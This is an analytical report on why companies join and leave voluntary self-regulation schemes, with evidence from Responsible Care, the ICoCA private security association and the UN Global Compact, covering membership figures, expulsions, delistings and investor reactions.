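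The industry later tightened Responsible Care. An industry representative responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King recalls in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) dates the start of outside monitoring to 2005 and cites a study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. Berliner and Prakash interpret this as a change in members' behaviour, although the departure of the dirtiest members would also lower the members' average pollution.

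### Programmes that expel members

If weak checks cause adverse selection, programmes that expel members for not complying should attract cleaner companies. Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this on four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to the summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003), dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply.

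This is what the theory predicts, but four programmes are too few to show that expulsion made the difference. They also differed in industry, customers and rules. An association whose members are already clean may find it easier to adopt strict rules, in which case its members' good conduct would explain the expulsions.

The National Association of Chemical Distributors shows that an association can expel members that don't meet its requirements. Nash reports that it suspended several companies for missing a reporting deadline in 1992, and that all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to have an outside firm review their environmental policies. After voting in 1998 to require on-site audits, it expelled nine more for refusing them.

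Many distributors wanted these audits. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check on their distributors, so a distributor might face a separate inspection from every manufacturer that supplied it, and one shared audit was less trouble. In the participation condition, the audit raised both M, market access, and F, fees and reporting. But the association refused to publish the names of the companies it had removed, so expulsion harmed them less than it might have.

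### Do Global Compact members improve?

Georg Kell, executive director of the UN Global Compact, said in 2010 that the Compact had deliberately kept its entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join, learn from others and improve. If that works, such a company's decision to join is a success for the regime, even though it makes membership weaker evidence of good conduct.

Berliner and Prakash tested whether members improve, using yearly ratings of 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which had joined the Compact. The ratings list "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste or a labour scandal in the supply chain. Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as cheap to acquire and concerns as expensive to remove. Earlier research supports this distinction. It found that a company's environmental concerns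 correlated with its actual pollution, but its strengths did not.

Future members had more strengths and more concerns than other companies even before they joined. Berliner and Prakash infer that companies joined partly to repair reputations that criticism had damaged. To separate the effect of joining from these earlier differences, they compared the change in members' ratings after joining with the change in other companies' ratings over the same years. Members' strengths rose by 1.45 standard deviations more than those of non-members, and their concerns rose by 0.71 more. Members had taken cheap steps while their record on expensive matters got worse.

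The evidence that members got worse is weaker than the evidence that they did not get better. Only 42 companies joined, and 83 percent of the company records showed no concerns, so one or two new concerns could move a company far from the average. When Berliner and Prakash counted concerns and strengths directly and again compared each company with its own past, the rise in concerns was on the edge of statistical significance and the rise in strengths could have been due to chance. Membership may also attract attention from journalists and raters, who then find problems that already existed. Berliner and Prakash tried to correct for this with a model that allows for companies nobody had examined closely, but it could not also account for each company's fixed characteristics.

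### Why leaders may want laggards inside

Companies such as Dow and DuPont stayed in Responsible Care, which is puzzling if poor performers dilute a regime's name. King, Lenox and Michael Barnett's explanation, as Lenox summarises it, is that companies in an industry share a reputation, and one company's accident can harm all its rivals. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and other chemical companies' shares fell along with Union Carbide's. King and Lenox cite industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

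A company can't escape a shared reputation by leaving the association, and expelling a careless rival doesn't remove the danger, because the rival's plants will keep running. Suppose a laggard has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost a leading company $50 million, an expected loss to the leader of $1 million a year. If membership would halve the risk, having the laggard as a member is worth $500,000 a year to the leader. The leader would accept some weakening of the programme's reputation, as long as it cost less than that.

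The argument depends on membership making the laggard safer. Otherwise, the leader accepts the dilution for no benefit. King and Lenox's results suggest that Responsible Care did little to reduce members' routine emissions, though the results don't cover the risk of accidents. They also note that a trade association can protect its members by changing what the public believes, without fixing the underlying problem. Leaders might then value a long membership list even if nobody's conduct improved. Lenox nevertheless recommends that leaders expel noncompliant companies and try to get outsiders to distinguish members from the rest of the industry.

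Adverse selection and shared reputation can operate together. Laggards may join to deflect criticism while leaders tolerate them. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about who leaves and who gains.

| Event | If members mainly want a name that sets them apart | If members mainly want to protect the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performers join | Good members leave | Leaders stay and press the newcomers to improve |
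| A non-member has an accident | Members suffer less than other non-members | Members and other non-members suffer alike |
| The sponsor expels a laggard | The remaining members gain | The remaining members gain little, and may lose |

Responsible Care's record up to 1996 fits the right-hand column better. Membership was stable, and the companies most exposed to the industry's reputation were the most likely to belong. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join, which fits both explanations because they had the most to hide and the most to learn. Share prices would provide a sharper test. If an accident at a non-member's plant hurt members' share prices as much as other companies', investors were not treating membership as a sign of safety. It would also help to know which companies joined and left just before and after a programme introduced audits, especially if their earlier conduct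 was recorded.

American nuclear power companies found a way to punish poor performers without expelling them from their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects members' plants, with the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. An operator could not avoid that penalty by resigning from the institute, because the commission's powers did not depend on membership.

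## Why do private security companies join and leave ICoCA?

ICoCA's code of conduct began as a pledge that any private security company could sign for free. Three years later, companies that wanted to stay associated with it had to pay dues and accept oversight. The membership figures before and after that change show how many companies accepted those terms, and ICoCA's later records help explain why others have joined since.

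### From a free signature to a paid membership

On 9 November 2010, 58 companies signed the code, according to *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (ICoC)*, a guide from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA). Mondaq's *New charter outlines concrete steps to implement the international code of conduct* put the total above 590 by March 2013, and Clapham, Jerbi and colleagues (2013), in *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers*, counted 708 that September. The association started that month with 135 companies, according to GardaWorld, a Canadian security company, so at most 19 percent of the signatories had joined by then.

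The participation condition suggests that a small benefit to a company's reputation was enough to justify signing, which required almost nothing of it. Members also had to pay dues, submit reports and risk an inspector finding something wrong, while clients were only beginning to ask for membership.

Inspections can't explain the fall, because ICoCA had not started them. Members approved a certification procedure in mid-2015, as ICoCA's *General Assembly of Intl. Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers'* (2015) reports. They adopted other key procedures in September 2016, which moved the association into its operational phase, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Intl. Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers' Association adopts new*. The dues and the prospect of oversight apparently deterred most signatories. Some may have been waiting to see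 the rules before agreeing to them, and others may have closed or left the business since signing. The figures don't show whether the companies that dropped out behaved worse than those that joined.

| Date | Companies | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 58 | Signatories of the code |
| September 2013 | 708 | Signatories of the code |
| September 2013 | 135 | Founding members of ICoCA |
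| October 2017 | 101 | Members |
| January 2018 | 96 | Members |
| Late 2020 | About 100 | Members |
| October 2023 | 129 | Members and affiliates |
| December 2024 | 158 | Members and affiliates |
| October 2025 | 177 | Members and affiliates |
| April 2026 | 189 | Members and affiliates |

The lowest figure in the series, 96, comes from ICoCA's (2018) minutes of its January board meeting. The 2020 figure comes from FDFA's *10 years of the International Code of Conduct for Private Security*. In October 2023 ICoCA (2023) reported that membership had grown 13 percent in 2022 and 16 percent since the start of 2023. Applied backwards from 129, these rates imply about 111 companies at the end of 2022 and 98 a year earlier. Membership therefore stayed close to 100 from 2016 to 2021 and then nearly doubled in a little over four years.

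### Arrivals and departures

Companies continued to join and leave ICoCA in the years when its total membership was flat. ICoCA (2017) reported that 23 companies joined and 23 left from its September 2016 general assembly to October 2017. Membership was 101 at the start and end of that period, and the departures equalled 23 percent of it.

Smaller companies seem to have left at a much higher rate than larger ones. Fourteen of the companies that left were in the first of three revenue bands, presumably the one for the smallest companies, and two were in the third. In October 2017, the first band had 43 members and the third had 25. The comparison is rough because ICoCA changed the bands in August 2017. The departures also followed the start of the operational phase, when membership became more demanding.

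The secretariat asked former members why they had left in 2016 and 2017, but ICoCA did not publish the answers. The January 2018 minutes mention only the complexity of the market and the "dynamics of the Maritime Security Industry". In October 2017, 44 of ICoCA's 101 members worked at sea, 16 of them exclusively.

ICoCA's quarterly updates for 2024 and 2025 give a more detailed picture.

| Quarter | Approved | Terminated | Companies at the end |
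|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 8 | 2 | 144 |
| Second, 2024 | 3 | 5 | 142 |
| Fourth, 2024 | 11 | 3 | 158 |
| First, 2025 | 4 | 1, and 2 merged | 161 |
| Third, 2025 | 4 | 2 | 172 |

In these five quarters ICoCA approved 30 companies and terminated 13. It terminated about ten a year, or 7 percent of an average membership of 155. Even in the second quarter of 2024, when it terminated more companies than it approved, the list shrank by only two (ICoCA, 2024).

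The true number of departures may be higher. ICoCA (2024) reported two terminations in its public update for the first quarter of 2024, but the minutes of its April board meeting list four departures, which the secretariat called a "natural attrition rate" (ICoCA, 2024). The update's count of terminations may leave out companies that resigned. The two documents also give different membership totals, 144 and 140. The figures for early 2025 are inconsistent too. ICoCA (2024) put membership at 158 in December 2024. Adding four approvals and subtracting three exits gives 159, but ICoCA (2025) reported 161.

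The third quarter of 2024, for which figures are missing, supports the same conclusion. The fourth-quarter figures add up only if membership was 150 at the end of September, eight more than in June. In September ICoCA (2024) told its board that 14 companies had joined in the last quarter and that three were to receive termination letters. If all 14 were on the list by the end of the month, six companies must have left. But even if actual departures were double the reported terminations, the rate would be about 13 percent a year, well below the rate in 2016 and 2017.

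### Why companies leave

ICoCA gives no reasons for terminations in these updates, but its board minutes include some, most often money. In January 2018 the board approved termination letters to companies that had not paid their dues after several reminders. Three companies, from Nigeria, Switzerland and Ukraine, withdrew in the third quarter of 2023, and all three cited fees. Two of them were small. ICoCA budgeted for about 573,000 Swiss francs in dues in 2018, or roughly 6,000 francs for each of the 96 companies, not counting the cost of certification and staff time.

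ICoCA responded at the end of 2023 by lowering the fee for very small companies. ICoCA (2025) reported in May that the lower fee had reduced departures among small companies whose revenue was falling. It published no figures, but the claim is plausible, since such companies may have valued membership at more than the new fee but less than the old one. Some companies may also stop paying as a way to leave without formally withdrawing.

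ICoCA could have removed many more companies for failing to obtain certification than it did. In mid-2017 ICoCA (2017) warned newly admitted companies that their membership would expire unless they obtained certification within a grace period. That October only 9 of the 101 members were certified. Strict enforcement would eventually have removed most members, along with the dues that supplied about half of ICoCA's budgeted income. ICoCA instead introduced transitional membership, which gave companies more time. It still allows them generous time. A certificate that ICoCA (2024) issued to NEC Security Services, a Ugandan company, in August 2024 runs until the end of 2026.

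This looks like the problem that van 't Veld and Kotchen describe, in which a sponsor is lenient with its members because it would lose by expelling them. But many companies also had trouble finding an acceptable certifier. ICoCA had approved only 8 certification bodies by 2023, and 15 by June 2025. Certification has since become much more common. Of the 177 companies on the list at the end of October 2025, 85 were certified.

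Departures over misconduct are the hardest to trace. The minutes of six board meetings between October 2023 and June 2025 record no terminations for misconduct. In April 2024, the secretariat told the board about alleged human rights abuses by a member in east Africa, which it was discussing with the company, its client and the governments concerned.

ICoCA may keep bad companies out instead of expelling them later. ICoCA (2023) reported that it assesses applicants against 550 indicators, looks for signs of criminality and human rights abuse, and checks owners and managers against sanctions lists. The secretariat recommended rejecting one applicant in October 2023 and reported the rejection of a Ugandan company in April 2024. It attributes the low level of concern about existing members to this screening. Few expulsions could equally mean that ICoCA misses misconduct or deals with it privately,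 and outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right.

Some departures result from mergers, such as the two in early 2025, and others may follow a loss of business. The secretariat reported in May 2025 that many security companies had lost their contracts with humanitarian agencies because of aid cuts. A company that loses such contracts may leave because it can't afford the dues or no longer has a client that cares about membership.

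### Buyers as the reason to join

In April 2026 the secretariat told the board that growth was "largely driven by tendering requirements" and that clients in markets such as Iraq and Somalia increasingly insisted on certification. ICoCA (2026) estimated that clients drive about 90 percent of market demand. It gave no source for this broad estimate, which is not a count of companies' reasons for joining. The secretariat had already reported in October 2023 that tenders were driving membership, especially in Iraq and Afghanistan.

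Iraq has more ICoCA companies than any other country. By early 2024, more of them had their headquarters in Basra than in Baghdad, and all those based in Baghdad also had offices in Basra, mainly because the oil companies are there. By late 2025, most of the larger security companies in Iraq belonged to ICoCA, according to ICoCA (2025).

Membership and client requirements can also reinforce each other. In an appeal for support, ICoCA (2022) wrote that growing numbers of clients make membership mandatory in markets, such as Iraq, where it already has a "critical mass" of members. If only 3 of 30 local companies belong, a client that requires membership is left with three bidders, who can charge more. If 20 belong, it loses little competition. Each company that joins therefore reduces what the requirement costs the client, and the requirement then brings in more companies, the reverse of an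 exit cascade. Tender rules in Iraq may thus be partly a result of ICoCA's growth there as well as a cause of it.

### How one pipeline changed a local market

A single client's influence is easier to see in Uganda. Before 2023, four ICoCA companies operated there, all international. By May 2025 there were ten. The secretariat attributed the increase mainly to the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, a project to carry oil from Uganda to the Tanzanian coast. The pipeline's tender document referred to ICoCA by April 2024, and by April 2026 every security company working on the project had to be a member.

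A requirement like this can make joining worthwhile even for a company that is unlikely to win the work. If joining costs $30,000 a year and a contract would earn the company $200,000 a year, a 15 percent chance of winning is enough to justify joining. Several companies may therefore join for each one that gets a contract.

The increase of six companies resulted from both the pipeline client's rule and ICoCA's recruiting, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. ICoCA staff visited Uganda three times between early 2023 and May 2025, and in November 2024 the association helped train more than 70 local security managers. The tender document mentioned ICoCA only after the secretariat had lobbied for it.

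Many of the Ugandan companies first joined as affiliates and then began working towards certification. The secretariat reports that some of them expect certification to become mandatory in Uganda. If they are right, companies that wait could be shut out while they go through an audit, so it makes sense to start early.

### Who stays out?

A company whose clients choose the cheapest bid has little to gain from ICoCA, because membership raises its costs and it can't recover them by charging more. At the June 2025 meeting, board members discussed how to reach clients "focused solely on low-cost procurement", according to ICoCA (2025). The association's director has also approached clients directly. In its 2025 member directory, ICoCA (2025) encourages clients to urge any unlisted provider to join.

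Other companies express interest but never apply. In the first half of 2024, ICoCA received 28 applications and another 80 expressions of interest. Some of the 80 may have applied later, but ICoCA doesn't publish how many did or why the others didn't. The secretariat acknowledged in 2023 that small companies are the most likely to find the dues too high.

The secretariat told the board in April 2024 that non-member companies in Iraq posed risks of modern slavery, human rights abuse and corruption, while compliance among ICoCA members was generally high. It did not compare the two groups. A well-run company that guards local shops may stay out because none of its clients have heard of the code.

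### The affiliate tier

Affiliation was at first an easier way to join, but ICoCA has added so many requirements for affiliates that in December 2023 the secretariat called the gap between them and transitional members "narrow". The main remaining difference was that affiliates did not have to work towards an outside certificate.

The affiliate tier accounts for most of the growth in ICoCA's total. At the end of October 2025, ICoCA had 85 certified members, 22 transitional members and 70 affiliates. Without the affiliates, there were 107 companies, only six more than in October 2017 and fewer than the 135 that founded the association. But nearly four in five of the 107 were certified, compared with one in eleven in 2017.

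Some affiliates later become certified. Between January and June 2025 the number of certified companies rose from 66 to 75 while the number of affiliates fell from 73 to 71. The share of new companies that join as affiliates has also fallen, from five of the eight approved in the first quarter of 2024 to 12 of the 34 that joined in the year to October 2025. Other affiliates stay at that level because, according to the secretariat, they can't obtain the necessary ISO certificate or have no clients who want it.

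The drawback is that the name "ICoCA member" now covers companies with quite different obligations. ICoCA adds to the confusion by calling affiliates members. In its May 2025 minutes it included affiliates in a count of "165 members", and in its June minutes it called one Egyptian company an "Affiliate Member". A buyer who reads "ICoCA member" in a bid could easily assume that an outside auditor has certified the company, and would have to check the public register to find out. The board discussed changing the three-category structure in December 2023, but all three categories were still in use in 2026.

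### Reputation, mission and an interested witness

The secretariat told the board in 2026 that tenders don't explain the spread of members across so many countries. It suggested that diplomacy also helped, as when Swiss embassies required certification in their contracts, and that some companies joined because they agreed with ICoCA's mission, often after contact with civil society groups. The embassy contracts are another case of joining for access to buyers, since an embassy that hires guards is a client. Agreement with the mission is a separate motive, but the secretariat did not say how many companies joined for that reason.

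Affiliates are the best place to look for companies that joined for reasons other than a contract. An affiliate whose clients don't demand certification still pays dues and submits to monitoring. It may believe in the code, want a better reputation with the public or its staff, or hope to win a client that will ask for membership later. ICoCA's records don't show which of these reasons applies. Reputation is also hard to separate from market access when a company wants to impress buyers. For example, if an oil company hires only members because it trusts them more, members gain both.

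Prestige alone does not seem to have brought many companies in. In January 2018 the secretariat reported that new guidance for countries bidding to host the 2026 football World Cup referred to the code or the association. Despite this recognition, membership remained near 100 for almost four more years. The later growth fits better with requirements attached to particular contracts. But it also followed a recruitment drive that ICoCA launched in 2021 and the cheaper rate for very small companies, so it can't all be attributed to buyers.

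The secretariat's account warrants some caution because ICoCA depends increasingly on dues, and its main sales pitch to companies is that clients demand membership. In April 2024 Switzerland was the only government that had promised it core funding for the year, and the secretariat expected dues to cover core operating costs in 2026 at the earliest. The secretariat has also sometimes been too optimistic about ICoCA's growth. In April 2024 it predicted 170 to 180 member companies by the end of the year, but there were 158. In April 2026 it told the board that ICoCA had grown from 3 member governments in 2017 to 10, although its own update from October 2017 lists 7.

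The companies' own representatives provide some independent evidence that buyer access matters. At the January 2018 board meeting, when membership was at its lowest, the industry members stressed that more clients needed to treat ICoCA membership and certification as a key factor in choosing a supplier. They had no recruitment figures to defend and were describing what would make membership more valuable to companies like theirs. Together with the concentration of members around Basra's oil business and the growth in Uganda, this makes buyer access the best-supported explanation for most of the recent growth, even if the figure of 90 percent is little more than a guess.

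Departures could provide a stronger test of why companies join. If companies in Uganda joined mainly for the pipeline, those that fail to win contracts should leave, and more should follow when the security work ends, unless other clients have adopted the same requirement by then. Companies that joined out of conviction should stay. ICoCA could help by publishing the reason for each termination and the tier of each company that leaves.

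## Why has the UN Global Compact removed so many participants?

By June 2026 the UN Global Compact had delisted 20,671 participants, most of them because they did not file a required report. It still has more than 23,000 participants in over 160 countries. Joining is easy, but staying in takes a little work every year, and many companies stop doing it.

### Who joins?

Among big companies, size and public exposure make joining the Compact more likely. Bennie, Bernhagen and Mitchell (2007) studied the world's 2,000 largest companies in *The Logic of Transnational Action*. They expected companies to join to build a good name on human rights and the environment, and found that a company's own characteristics, its industry and political factors all influenced the decision. *The role of institutional pressures in shaping corporate social performance* (de Paula Cidade Miranda, 2014) used data on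 more than 4,000 listed companies and found that companies tended to follow their peers. Large companies and those in mining and other extractive industries were also more likely to join, perhaps because they face more scrutiny. Neither sample covers small private firms, which are the most likely to leave.

In *From norms to programs*, Berliner and Prakash (2012) found that companies joined the Compact more readily in countries with close ties to intergovernmental organisations, and less readily in countries with close ties to international campaign groups and charities. Both kinds of organisation support corporate responsibility, but they disagree about whether the Compact is strict enough. Lim (2012) reports in *The Global Expansion of Corporate Social Responsibility* that campaigners accused early members such as Nestlé and Coca-Cola of "bluewashing", or using the UN's good name to hide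 poor conduct.

*Globalization and commitment in corporate social responsibility* (Lim and Tsutsui, 2011) found the opposite for campaign groups. In its data on 99 countries from 2000 to 2007, links to international non-governmental organisations encouraged companies to sign up. It studied the Compact together with the Global Reporting Initiative, which publishes detailed guidelines for sustainability reports, so part of the disagreement may come from campaigners who disliked the Compact and promoted the Initiative. *Corporate citizens and the UN Global Compact* (Mitchell and Thissen-Smits, 2013) covered 145 countries and found that more companies joined in democracies and in countries where groups that act as a counterweight to business had also joined. A country's relationship with the UN made no detectable difference, which casts some doubt on the effect of intergovernmental ties as well.

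Lim and Tsutsui found that in developing countries, trade influenced companies' conduct more than foreign investment did. Drawing on earlier work by Cao and Prakash, Lim argues that an investor that owns part of a factory can inspect it, but a foreign buyer with a short contract can't easily investigate a supplier and may look for a recognised name instead. For an exporter, then, joining the Compact may bring some of the market access that attracts security companies to ICoCA.

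### From a missed report to removal

Under the current rules, a company that misses the July deadline becomes "non-communicating", and the Compact delists it on 1 January if it still has not reported. The UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Note* says that a late report restores the company's active status.

The Compact used to wait much longer before removing a company. According to the UN Global Compact's *630 Companies Delisted as Part of Integrity Measures* (2008), a company that missed one deadline became non-communicating, and one that missed two in a row became "inactive". The Compact removed it after a further year, about two years after the first missed deadline. A later rule, which still appears in the Compact's business handbook, allowed one year, and the present rule allows five months.

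Charities, universities and other non-business participants report on a different timetable, every two years, and the Compact delists them if they stay non-communicating for more than six months.

A delisted company can rejoin. Its chief executive writes to the UN Secretary-General to recommit to the principles, explain the removal and describe what the company has done about it. The company also files a report and pays any fees it still owes, and the Compact runs a background check. A company removed for a missed report faces no fixed waiting period.

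The UN Global Compact classifies delistings as either for "integrity reasons" or administrative. Integrity reasons include a missed report, a refusal to answer complaints from outsiders, persistent misuse of the UN's name and a court's finding of serious abuse. Administrative delistings cover withdrawals, mergers and the consolidation of a subsidiary's membership under its parent.

These labels are a poor guide to a company's conduct. A ten-person firm that forgot to return a questionnaire falls into the same class as a company convicted in court. The administrative class includes both companies that withdraw because they can't uphold the principles and companies that the Compact removes for not paying their annual contribution. In an early announcement carried by CSRwire, the Compact recognised that a company that fails to report may still be following the ten principles.

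### The first mass removals

The Compact adopted its reporting sanctions in 2004 and first used them on a large scale in January 2008, when it removed 394 companies. By late June it had removed another 236, for a total of 630. Georg Kell, then its executive director, made the club argument for expulsion when he said that the removals protected both the initiative's integrity and the companies that were serious about it.

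Membership still grew. In the same six months 701 companies joined, and the Compact had 4,619 business participants at the end. If no company left for any other reason, the year began with 4,548:

4,548 + 701 − 630 = 4,619

The Compact had a net gain of 71 companies, although it had removed 14 percent of those it started with. That removal rate was unusually high because the first removals cleared a backlog built up over several years.

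(The starting date is not entirely clear. Lim writes that the Compact began identifying and delisting companies in 2005 and that it removed 404 in 2007, which may be the January 2008 batch under another date. The Compact's own list also gives 20 June 2006 as the removal date of two Philippine companies.)

The total number of delisted companies passed 1,000 in October 2009, according to Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*. In 2014 the Compact expelled 657 companies, 372 of them in the second half, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*. Those 372 were about a tenth of the 3,760 participants with a report due in that half-year. Over the same months 729 companies joined, so the Compact expelled about one company for every two that joined. The 657 expelled over the full year were about 8 percent of the roughly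 8,000 companies then participating. That is close to ICoCA's recent rate of departures, although ICoCA demands far more of its members.

### How to read the totals

The Compact publishes a running total of delisted participants, which has risen steeply since 2024.

| Date | Total delisted | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 630 | Companies that failed to report |
| October 2009 | 1,005 | Companies that failed to report |
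| August 2024 | 16,095 | Participants that failed to report |
| September 2024 | 16,107 | Participants that failed to report |
| May 2025 | 19,165 | Participants delisted for any reason in the Compact's policy |
| April 2026 | 20,602 | The same |
| June 2026 | 20,671 | The same |

These totals are cumulative, so a company that the Compact removed in 2008 still counts towards the total for 2026, even if it closed in 2010. Between October 2009 and August 2024, the total rose by an average of about 1,000 a year.

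The later totals also include non-business bodies, such as Green Cross Korea and the Finnish branch of Junior Chamber International. Non-business bodies make up about a sixth of current participants, and they did not have to report until the Compact introduced a rule for them in October 2013. The Compact removed several of them on the same day, 31 October 2016.

The UN Global Compact also changed how it describes its list of removed participants. In September 2024 it still described them as participants removed for failing to report on time. By May 2025 it described them as participants delisted under its general policy, which also covers withdrawals and mergers. The Compact may have changed only the wording, but if it also added years of old withdrawals to the list, part of the increase did not come from new departures.

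### What happened on 1 January 2025?

Many of the participants on the UN Global Compact's list left on the same date, 1 January 2025. Four of the first ten participants on the June 2026 list left that day, all of them small firms, from Brazil, Ukraine, Croatia and Uganda. The April 2026 list gives the same date for small firms in China and Germany and for a much larger company, the Polish energy group Enea.

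On that day, the UN Global Compact removed companies that had not filed their 2024 reports, according to its *Is there a penalty for failure to submit the 2024 CoP?* Earlier removals had fallen on many different dates, but the new calendar put a year's removals on one day.

The list grew by 3,058 between September 2024 and May 2025, so the January removal can't have been much larger than that, unless the Compact also took many older names off the list. It was probably smaller, because the increase includes other departures in those months and perhaps some old withdrawals. Removing 3,000 participants would cut a membership of 20,000 by about 15 percent, nearly double the rate in 2014.

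Part of the explanation may be another backlog. The total rose by only 12 between the August and September 2024 counts, compared with a long-run average of more than 80 a month. The Compact may have removed few companies while it moved to the new calendar, then removed the accumulated non-reporters together. The following year fits this explanation. From May 2025 to April 2026, which includes the next annual removal, the list grew by 1,437, less than half as much.

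A third round of removals is due on 1 January 2027. In September 2026 the UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* page listed 4,718 names, equal to about a fifth of the companies in the Compact. If the next round is no larger than the last, fewer than a third of them will be removed and the rest will file their reports late. The first ten companies on the list had all joined since April 2024, though ten names are weak evidence about the others.

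### Which companies leave?

The largest study of departures is *Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020), by Rasche and colleagues. It covers all 15,853 businesses that were active in the Compact or had left it between 2000 and 2015. Small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones. Companies were less likely to leave if they had joined early or if their country had a local network, a group of participants that promotes the Compact nationally.

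The participation condition predicts this effect of size. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly report takes $2,500 of staff time at any company and that membership is worth one ten-thousandth of a company's sales. A company with sales of $5 million gains $500 from membership, so reporting leaves it $2,000 worse off. A company with sales of $5 billion gains $500,000 and would hardly notice the cost. A large company's report will usually cost more, but not a thousand times more. A large company may also publish a sustainability report anyway, for its investors or because a law requires it, and the Compact accepts that report.

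The finding on early joiners needs some care because an earlier conference paper, *What Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?* (2018), used the same number of businesses and reported that early joiners faced a higher risk of delisting. The published article reports the opposite, and it is the better guide because it is later and more thoroughly reviewed.

The abstracts don't explain the change, but it could come from differences in how researchers account for the length of time each company has been a member. Suppose early joiners have a 4 percent chance of removal each year and late joiners an 8 percent chance. After eight years, 28 percent of the early joiners have been removed, compared with 22 percent of the late joiners after three years. A simple count makes the early joiners look more likely to be removed, although their annual risk is half as large.

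If early joiners do leave less often, one possible reason is that they believed in the Compact's principles. They joined when few other companies had, while later joiners may have copied their peers without much interest in the principles. Early joiners have also had more time to make the report part of someone's job.

A local network could keep companies in by reminding them of the deadline, helping them with the report and introducing them to other members, which makes membership more valuable. But networks tend to form where companies are already interested. A fair test would compare the same country before and after its network opened.

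Knudsen (2011), in *Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact*, found that small firms were again more likely to be removed. After allowing for size and sector, companies were less likely to be removed if their country had well-functioning public institutions or, to a lesser extent, an internationally competitive economy and heavy investment abroad. Companies in such countries may be more used to filing reports, and may have more foreign partners who notice whether they do.

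This seems to conflict with Lim and Tsutsui's findings. They treated a missed report as a sign of "ceremonial" commitment and use of the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines as a sign of substantive commitment. Pressure from international campaign groups led to ceremonial commitment in developed countries and substantive commitment in developing ones. In Wadley's (2012) summary of the research, *Many companies fall short of social responsibility promises*, Lim and Tsutsui suggest that companies in liberal market economies use such pledges to avoid regulation.

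Both results can be true, because Knudsen studied where companies were most likely to be removed, while Lim and Tsutsui studied how the number of missed reports changed with outside pressure. Heavy pressure in a rich country may produce many half-hearted members, and so many missed reports, even if most members there still report. Lim's figures up to 2007 show how much a ranking depends on the measure used.

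| Country | Companies in the Compact | Companies that missed a report | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 472 | 129 | 27% |
| Argentina | 201 | 90 | 45% |
| Spain | 323 | 44 | 14% |
| Brazil | 169 | 44 | 26% |
| Italy | 113 | 36 | 32% |
| United States | 136 | 33 | 24% |
| Mexico | 274 | 33 | 12% |

France has the most missed reports, but Argentina has by far the highest share. Mexico has the lowest share of the seven countries in the table, including the rich ones, so national wealth alone doesn't explain the pattern.

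### Does removal hurt?

Researchers have tried to answer this with event studies of share prices. They estimate how much a company's shares would have moved given the movement of the rest of the market, and subtract that from the actual change. If the market's movement implied a fall of 1 percent and the shares fell by 3 percent, the "abnormal return" is minus 2 percent.

Amer's *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors* applied this method to companies that the Compact had listed as non-communicating. Their shares lost an average of 1.6 percent over five trading days around the event. The sample was about 120 companies listed in 2008 or 2011, according to *Financial Penalties for Firms Failing to Comply with the Global Compact*, a University of British Columbia blog post. In *Glass Houses?* (2009), Janney, Dess and Forlani also found that share prices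 reacted badly when a company missed its report.

For a company worth $10 billion, a fall of 1.6 percent is $160 million, far more than a report costs. If managers expected such a loss, hardly any listed company would miss the deadline. Perhaps they didn't expect it, since the sanction was new in 2008. Investors may also have treated the missed report as a symptom of a worse problem, such as a cash shortage or disorganized management, in which case filing the report would not have prevented the loss. Some companies in the sample missed their reports in 2008, when the financial crisis made it unusually hard to estimate how share prices would otherwise have moved.

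Both studies measure the reaction to the missed report. Under the old rules, removal came a year or more later, when investors already knew that the company had stopped reporting, so removal itself may do little extra harm. Most of the companies that leave are not publicly traded, so they have no share price to fall. A small Croatian firm removed in January 2025 would be affected only if a customer, lender or employee cared about the removal.

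Some large investors pressed companies to report. The UN Global Compact (2009) reports that in January 2009 a coalition of 38 investors wrote to the chief executives of 130 listed companies in the Compact and praised 25 of the companies for high-quality reports. A year later, a coalition with $1.8 trillion under management named 86 listed companies that had failed to report, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Companies fail UN's Global Compact*. This pressure, which small private firms don't face, helps explain why publicly traded companies leave less often.

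Evidence from share prices on what companies gain by joining is also mixed. Janney and colleagues studied 175 multinational companies and found that joining raised the share prices of European companies and lowered those of American ones. *The impact of the United Nations global compact on firm performance* (Orzes, Moretto and colleagues, 2020) cites two studies, of 146 Canadian and 244 French companies, in which investors valued membership. American investors may have seen the Compact as a cost or a legal risk (C and E in the participation condition), while European investors may have seen more of the benefit (R).

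Besides share prices, Orzes and colleagues examined the accounts of 810 listed companies. Joining was associated with faster sales growth and higher profitability, but not with any difference in labour productivity. The effect on profitability depended on whether a company was a supplier to the UN, which suggests that market access plays some part. An earlier study of 121 Spanish companies had found no effect on profitability. All of this evidence comes from listed companies. Companies that expect to grow may also be more willing to join, so part of the apparent benefit may be a reason for joining rather than a result of it.

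### What does a missed report show?

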